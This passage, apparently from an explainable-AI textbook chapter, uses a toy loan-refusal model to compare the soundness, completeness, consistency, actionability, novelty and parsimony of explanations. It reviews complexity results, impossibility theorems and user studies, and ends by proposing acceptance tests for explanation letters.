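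Counts also need a limit to compare them with. Researchers often cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. However, an item can be a familiar group of smaller ones, so the nine letters CIAFBINSA are only three items for someone who recognises the agencies. P can also reread the letter, so P's patience limits its length more than P's memory does.

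### Dropping what is redundant and dropping what matters

Each of P's minimal sufficient reasons omits age and either credit history or open loans, so it is shorter but still true. No single fact about P guarantees a refusal, so P's shortest sound reason has two conditions. Q's shortest sound reason has three.

If the lender cuts P's reason further, to "low income", the letter gets shorter, but the reason becomes a rule that is wrong about most of the people it covers.

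Some omissions fall between these two cases. P's attribution gives +0.2 to age. Leaving out age would hardly mislead P, but the other numbers would add up to −4.7 instead of −4.5. Giving P only one of the two minimal sufficient reasons is similar, because that reason is true but not the only one.

Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, distinguishes simplicity from modesty. A simpler explanation accounts for the same facts with fewer requirements. A more modest one makes a weaker claim, which the longer explanation implies. Deleting redundant conditions from a reason makes it both simpler and more modest, but may not produce the simplest reason.

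### Why the shortest reason is hard to find

The applicant with no points has a low income, a blemished history and many open loans, and is under 25. If the explainer drops income first, it ends up with "blemished history, many open loans and under 25". It can't drop any of these conditions without losing the guarantee of a refusal, so it stops. But "low income and blemished history" also guarantees the refusal, with one fewer condition.

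The shortest reason is easy to find for a model that adds up points. We start with the maximum of 8 points and subtract the points the applicant missed, largest first, until the total is below 4. For P, 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, so two conditions are enough. For Q, 8 − 2 − 2 − 1 = 3, so three are needed.

This works because each feature is always worth the same number of points. In a decision tree, the importance of one feature can depend on the others, so no single ranking is reliable. The explainer may have to try different combinations, and with 30 features there are 142,506 sets of five and about 30 million sets of ten. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the shortest reason is easy for models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold but NP-complete for decision trees. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every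 case.

Neural networks are even harder to explain briefly, because even checking whether a set of conditions guarantees the output can take a long search, while in a tree it is quick. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding a reason guaranteed to be even roughly as short as the shortest is also intractable.

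These results concern the worst case, and explainers often do better in practice. Finding a reason that cannot be cut further, though it may not be the shortest, is quick for decision trees. For networks, Bassan and colleagues train the model to output a short reason along with each prediction. The training minimises three things together:

total loss = prediction error + λ × failure of the reason to preserve the prediction + ξ × size of the reason

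The constants λ and ξ set how much each term counts. Without the last term, the network could always give the whole input as its reason. On images and text, a network trained this way produced short reasons much faster than searching for them after training, with similar predictive accuracy. But training only encourages the reasons to be short and sufficient, and does not guarantee either.

### What 95% certainty buys

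To get shorter reasons, many researchers give up the guarantee and accept a reason if the model gives the same output for, say, 95% of the cases that fit it. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of a bank customer who receives a few facts about her rejected loan application and is told that 95% of applicants with the same profile would also be rejected.

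Allowing a small chance of error can make an explanation much shorter. In one of their examples, a model has 1,000 yes-or-no features and a threshold of 1,250 points. The first feature is worth 1,000 points and each of the others is worth 1. For a case that has all the features, a guaranteed reason needs the first feature and any 250 others, or 251 in total. But if each of the other features is as random as a coin toss, about 500 of them will be present, and the first feature alone is enough with a probability of at least 99.9999%.

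Relaxing the guarantee can also make reasons much shorter on real data. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023), it made them 73.9% shorter on average for the German credit data and 86.6% shorter for another dataset. The shorter reasons held for 97% of cases on average.

The relaxation doesn't shorten the explanations for P or Q, but it does shorten those for approved applicants. The best single condition for P is "many open loans", and the model refuses only 53% of the applicants it covers. For Q, the best pair is "many open loans and under 25", and the model refuses 65% of the applicants it covers. A guaranteed reason for any approval needs two conditions, such as a high income and a clean history, whereas "high income" alone is right for 99.4% of the people it covers. The model refuses the other 0.6%, who are people like Q, and the exception matters a great deal to them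 even though it may not matter to the lender.

The shorter, probable reasons can also be harder to find, because adding a true fact can weaken a probable reason, though it never breaks a guaranteed one. The model refuses 60% of applicants with a blemished history and many open loans, but only 20% of those who also have a high income, as Q does. An explainer that drops one fact at a time can therefore miss a shorter reason that it could reach only by dropping two together. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that for decision trees it is NP-hard to find even a probable reason that cannot be cut further. They prove that the problem is easier for explanations of a whole model, because adding a feature never lowers the average over all applicants, even if it weakens the reason for one of them.

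For models that add up points, Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast method that works if the lender accepts a target very close to 95%, such as 94.9997%, instead of exactly 95%. The customer is unlikely to care about the difference.

### How strongly people prefer a single cause

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain the symptoms of an alien called Treda, who had purple spots and sore "minttels". One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

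In a second experiment, Lombrozo also told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. She estimated that the pair of diseases had to be about four times as probable as the single disease (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6) before students were equally likely to choose either. Even when the pair was ten times as probable, over a third chose the single disease.

This preference was much weaker when the students were told how many aliens had both diseases, so they no longer had to calculate that probability. When the pair was one and a half times as probable as the single disease, 61% of students without this figure chose the single disease, compared with 17% of those given it. People seem to rely on simplicity when they cannot easily work out the probabilities.

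Choosing the simpler explanation can also distort what people remember. In another experiment, participants saw pictures of aliens with and without each disease instead of reading the numbers. In one version, about 7% of the aliens had the single disease. Participants who chose it as the explanation later estimated that 19% had it, on average, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%.

P has no probabilities to check the lender's letter against, so P may find one reason more believable than two, which makes a short false letter more dangerous. These results also do not justify dropping a condition that P's explanation needs. Treda's single disease accounted for both symptoms, but a low income alone does not account for P's refusal.

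### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how different kinds of complexity affect people's use of an explanation. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Each explanation was a list of rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one was right, or said whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter that answer.

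| What the researchers varied | Approximate effect on response time |
|---|---|
| Number of newly defined concepts, from 1 to 5 | Up to 20 seconds more |
| Length, from 2 to 10 lines and from 2 to 5 items in each recommendation | Up to 10 seconds more |
| Number of times each condition appeared, from 2 to 5 | A few seconds at most, with no significant effect |

People also took longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time, by about 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for foods. This suggests that repeating a plain phrase is better than inventing a term such as "Category C" to save words.

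None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. They had also excluded people who failed the practice questions, and those people might have struggled most with the longer explanations. The study is therefore better evidence about what slows readers down than about how much complexity the public can handle.

### Whether smaller models help people

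Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either how it weighted them or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, except for one unusual apartment, the same predictions.

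As expected, people predicted the model's output best when it had two features and visible weights. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates.

People who could see the model's weights also corrected a serious mistake less than people who could not. The model gave bathrooms a large weight, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the strange layout. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The note made the display longer, but it directed people's attention to the problem.

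A small model's output is easier to predict, but a short list of the model's features may not help a loan officer notice when the model is wrong. A warning such as "few past applicants resembled this one" might help more, even though it makes the explanation longer.

### When people want more

Other studies have found that people prefer more complex explanations. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, built a system that explains a program's conclusions, such as whether a ship was fishing illegally, at several levels of detail. They tested it on 123 members of the public and five experts, who generally preferred the more complex explanations. But participants wanted the system to remove low-level logical steps, and gave lower ratings to explanations that included common knowledge or unnecessary background.

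Blom and colleagues also review earlier research. Zemla and colleagues found that people rated real explanations from websites such as Reddit more highly when they were longer and described more causal mechanisms. One suggested reason is that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people preferred detail even when it was causally irrelevant.

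The preference also depends on how the causes are related. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two separate effects, as with Treda's symptoms. The preference was modest when the two causes together produced a single effect, which is closer to P's case. It reversed under a third arrangement.

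These results are compatible if people dislike unnecessary causes but want enough causes to explain the outcome. A minimal sufficient reason would satisfy both preferences. However, people's liking for irrelevant detail does not fit this account, and is another reason not to choose an explanation's length by popularity alone.

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data used to train a real-estate recommendation tool. The information was shown either all at once or in steps. The 32 participants preferred the detailed versions, which increased their trust in the system and their sense of understanding it, but also took more mental effort. Showing the information in steps did not effectively reduce that effort, though it made people feel they had learned more.

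A web summary of the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), is more favourable to presenting detail in steps. According to it, people who saw the detailed version in steps wrote the best critiques of the system and reported about as little effort as those who saw summaries. This conflicts with the published abstract, which is safer to rely on. Also according to the web summary, participants were randomly assigned to one of four versions, which would mean only about eight people saw each. The study is therefore weak evidence about steps, whichever account is right.

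### Brevity by default, with detail on demand

The argument for starting with a short explanation is that readers' attention is limited. They can ask for more detail, but if a long explanation loses their interest, they may never reach the sentence that matters. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* reports that users of one system often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence. Detail can also make people too trusting. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues in which overly detailed explanations from a medical system increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none at all, avoided the over-reliance but reduced trust.

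A short explanation can hide discrimination. Q's attribution is +1.5 for income, −1.4 for credit history, −1.8 for open loans and −0.8 for age. If the lender's letters give only the two largest factors against each applicant, Q will read about open loans and credit history but not age, although the model would have approved Q at age 25. A factor that changes only a few percent of decisions, as religion did in Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, might never appear in such a letter.

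Even a reason that is guaranteed to be true can omit a factor that will matter later. The applicant with no points could truthfully be told that a low income and a blemished history were enough for a refusal. If they later get a high income and reapply while still under 25, their score will be 3 and the model will refuse them again, partly because of their age, which the first letter did not mention.

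The other objection is that readers cannot tell what has been left out. Someone given two reasons does not know whether there were two or twenty. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, found that people became less confident that they understood devices such as zips after trying to explain in writing how they work, particularly if they felt their explanation was incomplete. But few people will test themselves like this after reading a letter.

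The usual reply is to give a short explanation first and let readers ask for more. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* recommends layers of detail that the user controls, and the news readers in the eye-tracking study also wanted detail on demand. This answers the complaint that short explanations withhold information, but it only partly answers the two objections. People who do not suspect that their age affected the result have no reason to look for it in a later layer, and many will not read past the first.

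The first layer should therefore be true on its own, give the number of factors it leaves out, and include any legally sensitive factor that counted against the applicant, however few points the applicant lost for it. Q's could read: "We refused your application because of your credit history, your open loans and your age. A change in any one of these would have been enough for approval." A link underneath could lead Q or a regulator to the full table of points.

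## Why an explanation cannot have all six properties in full

The lender could give P any of the five explanations below. The table scores them with one measure for each property.

| Explanation | Soundness | Completeness | Consistency | Actionability | Novelty | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low income" | 37% | 98% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1.0 bit | 1 condition |
| "Low income and blemished history" | 100% | 80% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2.7 bits | 2 conditions |
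| "Low income and many open loans" | 100% | 27% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 4.3 bits | 2 conditions |
| All three rules for refusals | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 2.4 bits | 7 conditions |
| "You would have got the loan with a high income" | 100% | 6% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1.0 bit | 1 condition |

- Soundness is how often the explanation is right about the applicants it covers.
- Completeness is the share of refused applicants it accounts for. The counterfactual makes a claim only about people with P's profile, who are 6% of those refused.
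- Consistency here concerns similar cases. Changing one of P's features at a time gives four new profiles, and the model still refuses three of them. The score is how many of those three the same explanation would fit.
- Actionability is how many of the features it names would get P the loan if P changed that feature alone.
- Novelty is the rarity of the facts it cites about the applicant.
- Parsimony is the number of conditions.

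None of the five explanations is best on all six properties. The three rules together do best on soundness, completeness and consistency, but they are the longest explanation and name three features that would not help P by themselves. The counterfactual is true, short and useful, but it covers few people and cites only a common fact. Each of the five is better than each of the others on at least one property, so the lender must decide which properties matter most before choosing one.

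### Proved conflicts and common ones

Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. The only facts P and Q share are a blemished history and many open loans, and the model approves some applicants with both, so no single true rule can cover P and Q. A complete account of the refusals needs more than one rule, which makes it less parsimonious. Completeness and novelty also conflict by definition if novelty means rarity, but not if it means telling P something unexpected.

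Other conflicts are common but avoidable. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists several pairs of properties that can involve a trade-off, including soundness and stability across similar cases. But if a model treats similar people similarly, true explanations of it can be stable too. Soundness and parsimony also often conflict in practice, but P's minimal sufficient reasons are both short and true.

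A better explainer may remove a conflict of this second kind, but researchers have proved that no explainer can remove the conflicts below unless its designer gives up an assumption.

### Advice that helps but does not jump

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can meet both of two requirements. The first is that if some change within a person's reach would bring a good enough result, the attribution must point towards such a change. The second is that a small difference between two people must make only a small difference to their attributions.

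Suppose a lender looks only at the amount requested. It approves requests of £10,000 or less as personal loans and £20,000 or more as secured loans, and refuses everything in between. Applicants can change their request by up to £8,000. Because the amount is the only feature, the attribution is a single number, negative for "ask for less" and positive for "ask for more".

1. At £11,000, only asking for less works, because £20,000 is out of reach. The number must be negative.
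2. At £19,000, only asking for more works, so the number must be positive.
3. If the number changes smoothly between these amounts, it must be zero somewhere.
4. A zero recommends no change. But every amount in the refused range is within £5,000 of an approved one, so the applicant at that point could have got a loan and the attribution gives no help.

Fokkema and colleagues use a program that checks portrait photographs to illustrate the problem. The program accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When both are equally bright, darkening or lightening the background would help. For one such picture, LIME, SHAP and three gradient methods all produced flat maps that did not show any useful change.

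The proof works only if the two kinds of advice apply to overlapping ranges of requests. If applicants could change their request by only £4,000, nobody asking for between £14,000 and £16,000 could get a loan, so the attribution could be zero there without failing anyone. The conflict also disappears if every case on a straight line between two approved cases is also approved. Models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold meet this condition, so a version of our loan model with finely graded features would avoid the conflict if applicants could change every feature. But adding one squared term to such a model can bring the conflict back.

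A designer can give up smoothness by using a counterfactual that names the nearest approved amount. Its advice jumps at £15,000 from "ask for £5,000 less" to "ask for £5,000 more". Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first when it is the explanation's purpose. The designer could instead drop the assumption that each person gets a single piece of advice. "We would approve £10,000 or less, or £20,000 or more" is true for everyone in the refused range and is only a few words longer.

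### Attributions that add up

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that additively complete attributions can fail to do better than guessing when used to decide what to change.

Suppose a model's only feature is income. The attribution for income must then equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If an applicant on £30,000 scores 5 and the average is 3, the attribution is +2. Two models can both produce these numbers even if the score rises with income around £30,000 in one and falls in the other, because they can differ in how they score people on much higher or lower incomes. The applicant therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether earning more would help.

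The same construction works with many features if the method is also linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Whatever rule a person uses to interpret the attribution:

lowest chance of being right when an increase helps + lowest chance of being right when it hurts ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem assumes that the model can take many shapes, as neural networks can, that some baseline cases are far from the applicant, and that features have more than a few possible values. Our loan model has only yes-or-no features and a fixed, simple form, so the theorem does not apply to it.

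The limit concerns the least favourable models, so attributions might still do well on ordinary ones. The paper therefore tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. The paper found no way to know in advance which method would work.

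The assumption to give up here is additive completeness, because P wants to know what would have changed the decision and has little use for numbers that add up. Someone who wants to know what a change would do can make the change and run the model, though this takes computing time. In one example in the paper, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. The check raises no false alarms and detects over 90% of sensitive models, provided the output cannot change too sharply.

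### Reasons drawn from a sample

Often nobody can check a reason against every possible case, so the explainer uses a sample, such as past applications. In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) proved that four modest requirements then conflict:

- every case in the sample gets an explanation
- the explanation cites only facts about that case
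- it has no condition that the sample shows to be unnecessary
- reasons for different outcomes never fit the same person.

Their proof uses a sample of three cases with three outcomes. For example, a lender might approve applicants, refuse them or refer them to a clerk.

| Income | Open loans | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Many | Refused |
| High | Few | Approved |
| Low | Few | Referred |

The only reason for the refusal that has no unnecessary condition is "many open loans". "Low income" cannot be the reason, because the lender referred another applicant with a low income. Similarly, the reason for the approval has to be "high income". An applicant with a high income and many open loans would fit both the reason for refusal and the reason for approval.

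Amgoud and colleagues would give up parsimony. They argue that legislators require an explanation for everyone and that explanations should not be erroneous, so they would accept unnecessary conditions. The resulting explanations can be long. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each, "gives milk" is enough to explain why an antelope counts as a mammal. But for an explanation that could not clash with any other valid reason in the sample, they needed 14 features, none of which they could remove.

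They also fitted a decision tree that agreed with the model on all 101 animals, and explained the tree instead. The reason for the antelope was again "gives milk", and the tree's reasons never contradict each other. But they are guaranteed to hold only for the tree, which may disagree with the model about other animals, so this solution loses some soundness.

The lender can do better by checking all 16 profiles instead of relying on a sample. P's two minimal sufficient reasons then meet all four requirements, with necessity judged over every profile.

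Short reasons drawn from a sample can also become inconsistent as the sample grows. "Many open loans" stops being a valid reason for refusal once the lender adds an approved applicant with many open loans to the sample. Amgoud and colleagues prove that this conflict also holds in general.

### What a counterfactual can promise

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, applied the same approach to counterfactuals and found seven combinations of requirements that no explainer can meet. One combination asks for a counterfactual that

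- exists for every case
- names only feature values that the person does not already have
- would change the decision for anybody with the same original decision, whatever their other features.

They call the second requirement "novelty", although such values need not surprise anyone.

The loan model is a counterexample. Take an applicant under 25 with a low income, a clean history and few open loans, whom the model approves with exactly 4 points. An auditor asks what would have led to a refusal. The values this applicant lacks are a high income, a blemished history, many open loans and being 25 or over. But someone with all four of those values also scores 4 and gets the loan, so no subset of these values guarantees a refusal. The model would have refused this applicant if their history had been blemished, but it approves some other applicants with a blemished history.

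These two approved applicants also illustrate another of the impossible combinations. They have no feature value in common, so if an explanation must consist of facts about the applicant, the lender cannot give the same explanation to everyone with the same decision. This rules out one strict kind of consistency. The proof assumes that an explanation is a list of feature values, so the lender can avoid the problem by printing the weights and the threshold instead.

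According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing counterfactual methods do not guarantee that the suggested change would work for everyone. P's counterfactual is an example, since a high income was not enough for Q. The lender could instead include something that is already true of P: "You would have got the loan with a high income, because you are over 25." A high income and being 25 or over add up to 4 points, so this reason holds for every applicant. The explanation has one more condition, but it would stop P from passing on bad advice to Q.

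### Who sets the priorities

The theorems limit what a designer can achieve but don't rank the properties by importance. Liao and colleagues asked 35 explanation researchers and 32 crowd workers to rate the importance of 12 criteria, on a five-point scale, for different uses of an AI system. Each researcher considered one of five applications, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. The crowd workers completed a training task on what each criterion meant, then considered an investment adviser. Only the researchers rated the criteria for improving a model, because most of the crowd workers had no relevant experience.

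The table gives each property's rank among the 12 criteria, first for researchers and then for crowd workers. Consistency here means that similar cases get similar explanations.

| Use of the explanation | Soundness | Completeness | Consistency | Actionability | Novelty | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | 1 / – | 6 / – | 2 / – | 7 / – | 11 / – | 8 / – |
| Judging what the system can do | 4 / 4 | 11 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 7 | 12 / 12 | 6 / 11 |
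| Making a decision with its help | 3 / 3 | 12 / 10 | 7 / 6 | 6 / 5 | 10 / 11 | 9 / 12 |
| Adjusting how it works | 4 / 2 | 7 / 9 | 5 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 12 / 11 | 10 / 12 |
| Learning about the subject | 2 / 2 | 5 / 6 | 3 / 1 | 10 / 9 | 11 / 12 | 8 / 11 |
| Auditing the model | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 5 | 8 / 8 | 12 / 11 | 9 / 12 |

Both groups ranked soundness first overall. The ranking of completeness varied most with the explanation's use. Researchers ranked it third for auditing but last for making a decision. Two criteria outside the six properties came closest to soundness overall. One was that an explanation should state its own limits, and the other was that it should show how certain the model is.

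Researchers rated parsimony 3.45 out of 5 on average, while the crowd workers rated it 2.98, their lowest rating for any criterion. Participants in later studies by Blom and colleagues and by Anik and Bunt also generally preferred fuller explanations. The crowd workers cared more than the researchers about having explanations tailored to them. For making decisions, researchers ranked the ability to ask follow-up questions first, while the workers ranked it seventh.

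These rankings are weak evidence about what to sacrifice. The samples were small, many ratings were close, and participants gave opinions about imagined tasks. They also rated each criterion separately, so they never had to trade one for another. The later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues points to the more basic problem that agreeing on priorities does not help people who do not know how to check an explanation's quality.

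Nobody in either survey considered P's situation. Liao and colleagues deliberately left out later aims such as contesting a decision, and none of their uses involved reversing one. The middling rank of actionability is therefore weak evidence of what refused applicants want.

The lender should not set the order alone either, because its interests differ from P's. It may prefer a short letter because a complete one would reveal the age rule to Q. It would be fairer to base the letter's priorities on the applicant's needs and the audit file's priorities on the regulator's needs.

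### Whether soundness is negotiable

Liao and colleagues suggest using their importance ratings as weights to combine a method's scores on all the criteria into one total for each use. We can apply this to P's five explanations, with the researchers' overall ratings for the six properties as the weights. To put every score between 0 and 1, we divide novelty by the highest value in the table and score parsimony as 1 divided by the number of conditions.

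| Explanation | Share of the maximum total |
|---|---|
| "Low income" | 77% |
| "Low income and blemished history" | 70% |
| All three rules for refusals | 69% |
| "You would have got the loan with a high income" | 68% |
| "Low income and many open loans" | 65% |

The top-ranked explanation is the only one that is wrong about most of the people it covers. Scaling the scores differently might change the ranking, but in any weighted sum a high score for parsimony can offset a low score for soundness.

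It makes sense to treat soundness as a fixed minimum because the other properties are worth little without it. False advice wastes P's effort, surprising but false information misleads P, and participants in Baer and colleagues' study learned almost nothing from explanations that were 70% sound.

The first of two serious objections is that explainers for large neural networks are rarely exactly right, so a strict minimum would leave many people with no explanation. The lender can often deal with this by weakening the claim, for example by changing "The model refuses all applicants like you", which may be false, to "The model refuses 95% of applicants like you", which may be true. Both groups in the surveys wanted explanations to state their limits, which suggests that readers would welcome such wording.

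The other objection is that beginners need simple explanations, even if these are less accurate. Kulesza and colleagues advised designers to reduce soundness before completeness, and some of the survey's participants were willing to give up some soundness when users are first learning what a system can do. But one participant's reason was that "some omission on details may be beneficial for first-comers", which is an argument for giving up completeness. An explanation can omit a great deal without saying anything false, as "Your low income was one of the reasons" does for P.

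The minimum could be lower where errors do little harm. For a loan, the lender could require every statement in its letters to be true as worded, and then trade off the other five properties against each other to suit the reader. P would get the counterfactual that mentions age, and the auditor would get all three rules.

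## Turning the properties into requirements and tests

If the lender promises that every statement in its letters will be true, someone has to check the letters before they go out. Engineers would write an acceptance test for this, which sets a measurement and a threshold that the finished system must meet. Developers find such tests hard to write for explanations. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at the lorry maker Daimler Truck to write and check explanation requirements for a safety feature. The practitioners disagreed about what an explanation was, and wrote vague requirements that they could not measure. When checking the requirements, they often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations helped anyone. These are early findings from one company, but they suggest that testing can go wrong as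 early as when the requirements are written.

### From a property to a requirement

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, argue that a system is explainable only in certain respects and to certain groups. Köhl and colleagues built this into a definition that requires an explanation to make any representative of a target group understand a given aspect of the system in a given context. *In Terms of Explainability* compares this definition with later ones, including Chazette's, which requires an explanation only to contribute to the person's understanding.

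The lender's letter fails under Köhl's wording if even one typical applicant cannot follow it, whereas almost any true sentence passes under Chazette's. Langer and colleagues recommended a definition with parameters, so that people could measure particular aspects of explainability. The lender can fill in these parameters in seven steps.

1. Name the explainee and the purpose. A refused applicant who is deciding whether to reapply needs a different explanation from an auditor who is looking for discrimination.
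2. Choose the sense of the property. "Complete" could mean that every refused applicant gets a reason, or that the letter accounts for every factor that cost the applicant points.
3. Choose a measure. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, check whether a surrogate makes the same decisions as the model and also whether it relies on the same features. The surrogate that used addresses instead of income would do well on decisions but fail on features.
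4. Fix the cases. The rule "low income, therefore refused" looked twice as sound on profiles as it did on applicants.
5. Set a threshold, and check that some true explanation could meet it.
6. Decide who runs the test. The team that built the explainer has an incentive to pick easy cases.
7. Decide when to test again. If the lender raised its threshold to 5 points, P's counterfactual would no longer be true, and age would become redundant among Q's reasons, because nobody with a blemished history and many open loans could score 5.

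The lender then has to write the result down. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, surveyed 20 practitioners and drew up a guideline with ten properties of a well-written explanation requirement. For example, the requirement should be verifiable, cover only one thing, and state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. The lender's soundness requirement might be: "When the model refuses an application, the letter software lists reasons such that the model refuses every profile that fits them."

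Obaidi and colleagues also built a tool in which a language model drafts requirements and checks them against the guideline. Six practitioners wrote requirements about a quarter faster with it, and 18 developers saw no significant difference in quality. But one of the tool's requirements called for explanations "to make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how to tell whether they had worked.

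The guideline does not cover whether a requirement is correct. The practitioners ranked correctness among the most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can judge it from the text alone. A precise requirement can still be the wrong one, and sometimes the right response to a request for an explanation is to change the system. For example, if applicants keep asking why their age counts, the lender could stop using age in its decisions.

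Explanations can also conflict with a system's other requirements. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) cites a literature review by Chazette and colleagues, which found that explanations can harm performance and security and raise development costs. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022) reports that Köhl and colleagues suggest putting explainability in a diagram with the other requirements to reduce conflicts. The Daimler Truck practitioners tried such diagrams and could use them to discuss trade-offs, but found them complicated.

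### A specification for the loan letters

Suppose a lender is explaining a refusal to an applicant with no technical training, to help them decide whether to contest it or what to change before reapplying. The lender assumes applicants can raise their income and pay off loans, but cannot change their age or quickly repair their credit history. The table gives one acceptance test for each property.

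| Property | What the test checks | Cases | Threshold | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The model refuses every profile that fits the stated reasons | All 16 profiles | 100% | Program |
| Completeness | The letter names every feature that cost the applicant points, or gives the number it leaves out | The 7 refused profiles | All 7 | Program |
| Consistency | The applicant gets the same letter each time the explainer runs | The 7 refused profiles, 100 runs each | All 7 | Program |
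| Actionability | Changing any one changeable feature named in the letter would bring approval, unless the letter warns that it would not | Refused applicants, in their real proportions | 95% | Program, once people have decided what applicants can change |
| Novelty | The letter gives a true reason that the applicant did not expect | A sample of refused applicants, who list the reasons they expect before reading | 25% | People |
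| Parsimony | The letter gives no more than three reasons, none of them redundant | The 7 refused profiles | All 7 | Program |

We can apply these tests to two explainers. The first gives "low income" as the reason for every refusal. The second gives the shortest sound reason and breaks ties by choosing the one with the rarest value. It gives "low income and many open loans" to P and the three other low-income profiles with many loans. It gives "low income and blemished history" to the remaining two low-income profiles, and it gives Q all three reasons that apply to Q.

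The novelty test needs real readers. For this example, suppose that all refused applicants expect income and credit history to count, and that none expect open loans or age to count.

| Property | Always "low income" | Shortest sound reason with the rarest value |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Fails: right for 6 of 8 low-income profiles | Passes: 100% |
| Completeness | Fails: 0 of 7 | Fails: 3 of 7 |
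| Consistency | Passes | Passes |
| Actionability | Passes: 97% | Fails: 92% |
| Novelty | Fails: 0% | Passes: 28% |
| Parsimony | Passes | Passes |

The false explainer passes three tests and the true one passes four, so counting passes would be a poor way to choose between them. If the lender set a minimum for soundness, it would reject the false explainer whatever its other results.

The actionability result depends on whether the lender counts profiles or applicants. Each explainer fails for two of the seven profiles. Both fail for the applicant with no points, who cannot get approval by changing one feature. The false explainer also fails for Q, who already has a high income, and the true one fails for P, for whom clearing the loans would not be enough. P's profile is four times as common as Q's, which puts the true explainer below the 95% threshold. With a threshold of 90%, both would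 pass.

The novelty threshold had to be low because 57% of refused applicants lost points only for income and credit history. We assume applicants expect these reasons, so no true explanation could surprise this group. If the lender had set the threshold at half, no sound explainer could have passed. The test counts only true reasons because otherwise the false explainer would score for novelty by surprising Q with the claim that Q's income was low.

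The lender could fix the actionability failure by giving P the other sound reason, "low income and blemished history". P would then know to work on income, and the pass rate would rise to 98%. But P's letter would no longer mention the open loans, and the novelty score would drop to 22%, below its threshold. A better solution is to keep the original reason and add two sentences: "We refused your application because of your low income and your many open loans. One other factor also counted against you. A high income would have been enough for approval, but paying off your loans would not."

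With similar additions to the other letters, this explainer passes all six tests. The letters are longer, but the parsimony test limits only the number of reasons. If the lender cares about reading time, it needs to limit the number of words too. "One other factor" could also refer to the applicant's age without naming it. Since each requirement should cover only one thing, the lender would need a seventh requirement that letters mention age whenever it lowered the applicant's score.

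The explainer could also fail the consistency test later without any change to the model. It selects P's reason by rarity, so if having many open loans became more common among applicants than having a blemished history, P's profile would get a different letter. The lender should repeat the tests when its mix of applicants changes, as well as when it changes the model or the wording.

### Proving that applicants can know why

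The lender's soundness test covers every possible applicant, because there are only 16 profiles. Computer scientists have developed ways to prove similar things about larger systems, including systems in which people act repeatedly and see only part of what happens. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, write one requirement for a hiring system roughly as follows:

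always: if there is no offer, then for some attributes a and b, the applicant *knows* that applying with a and b would have brought an offer

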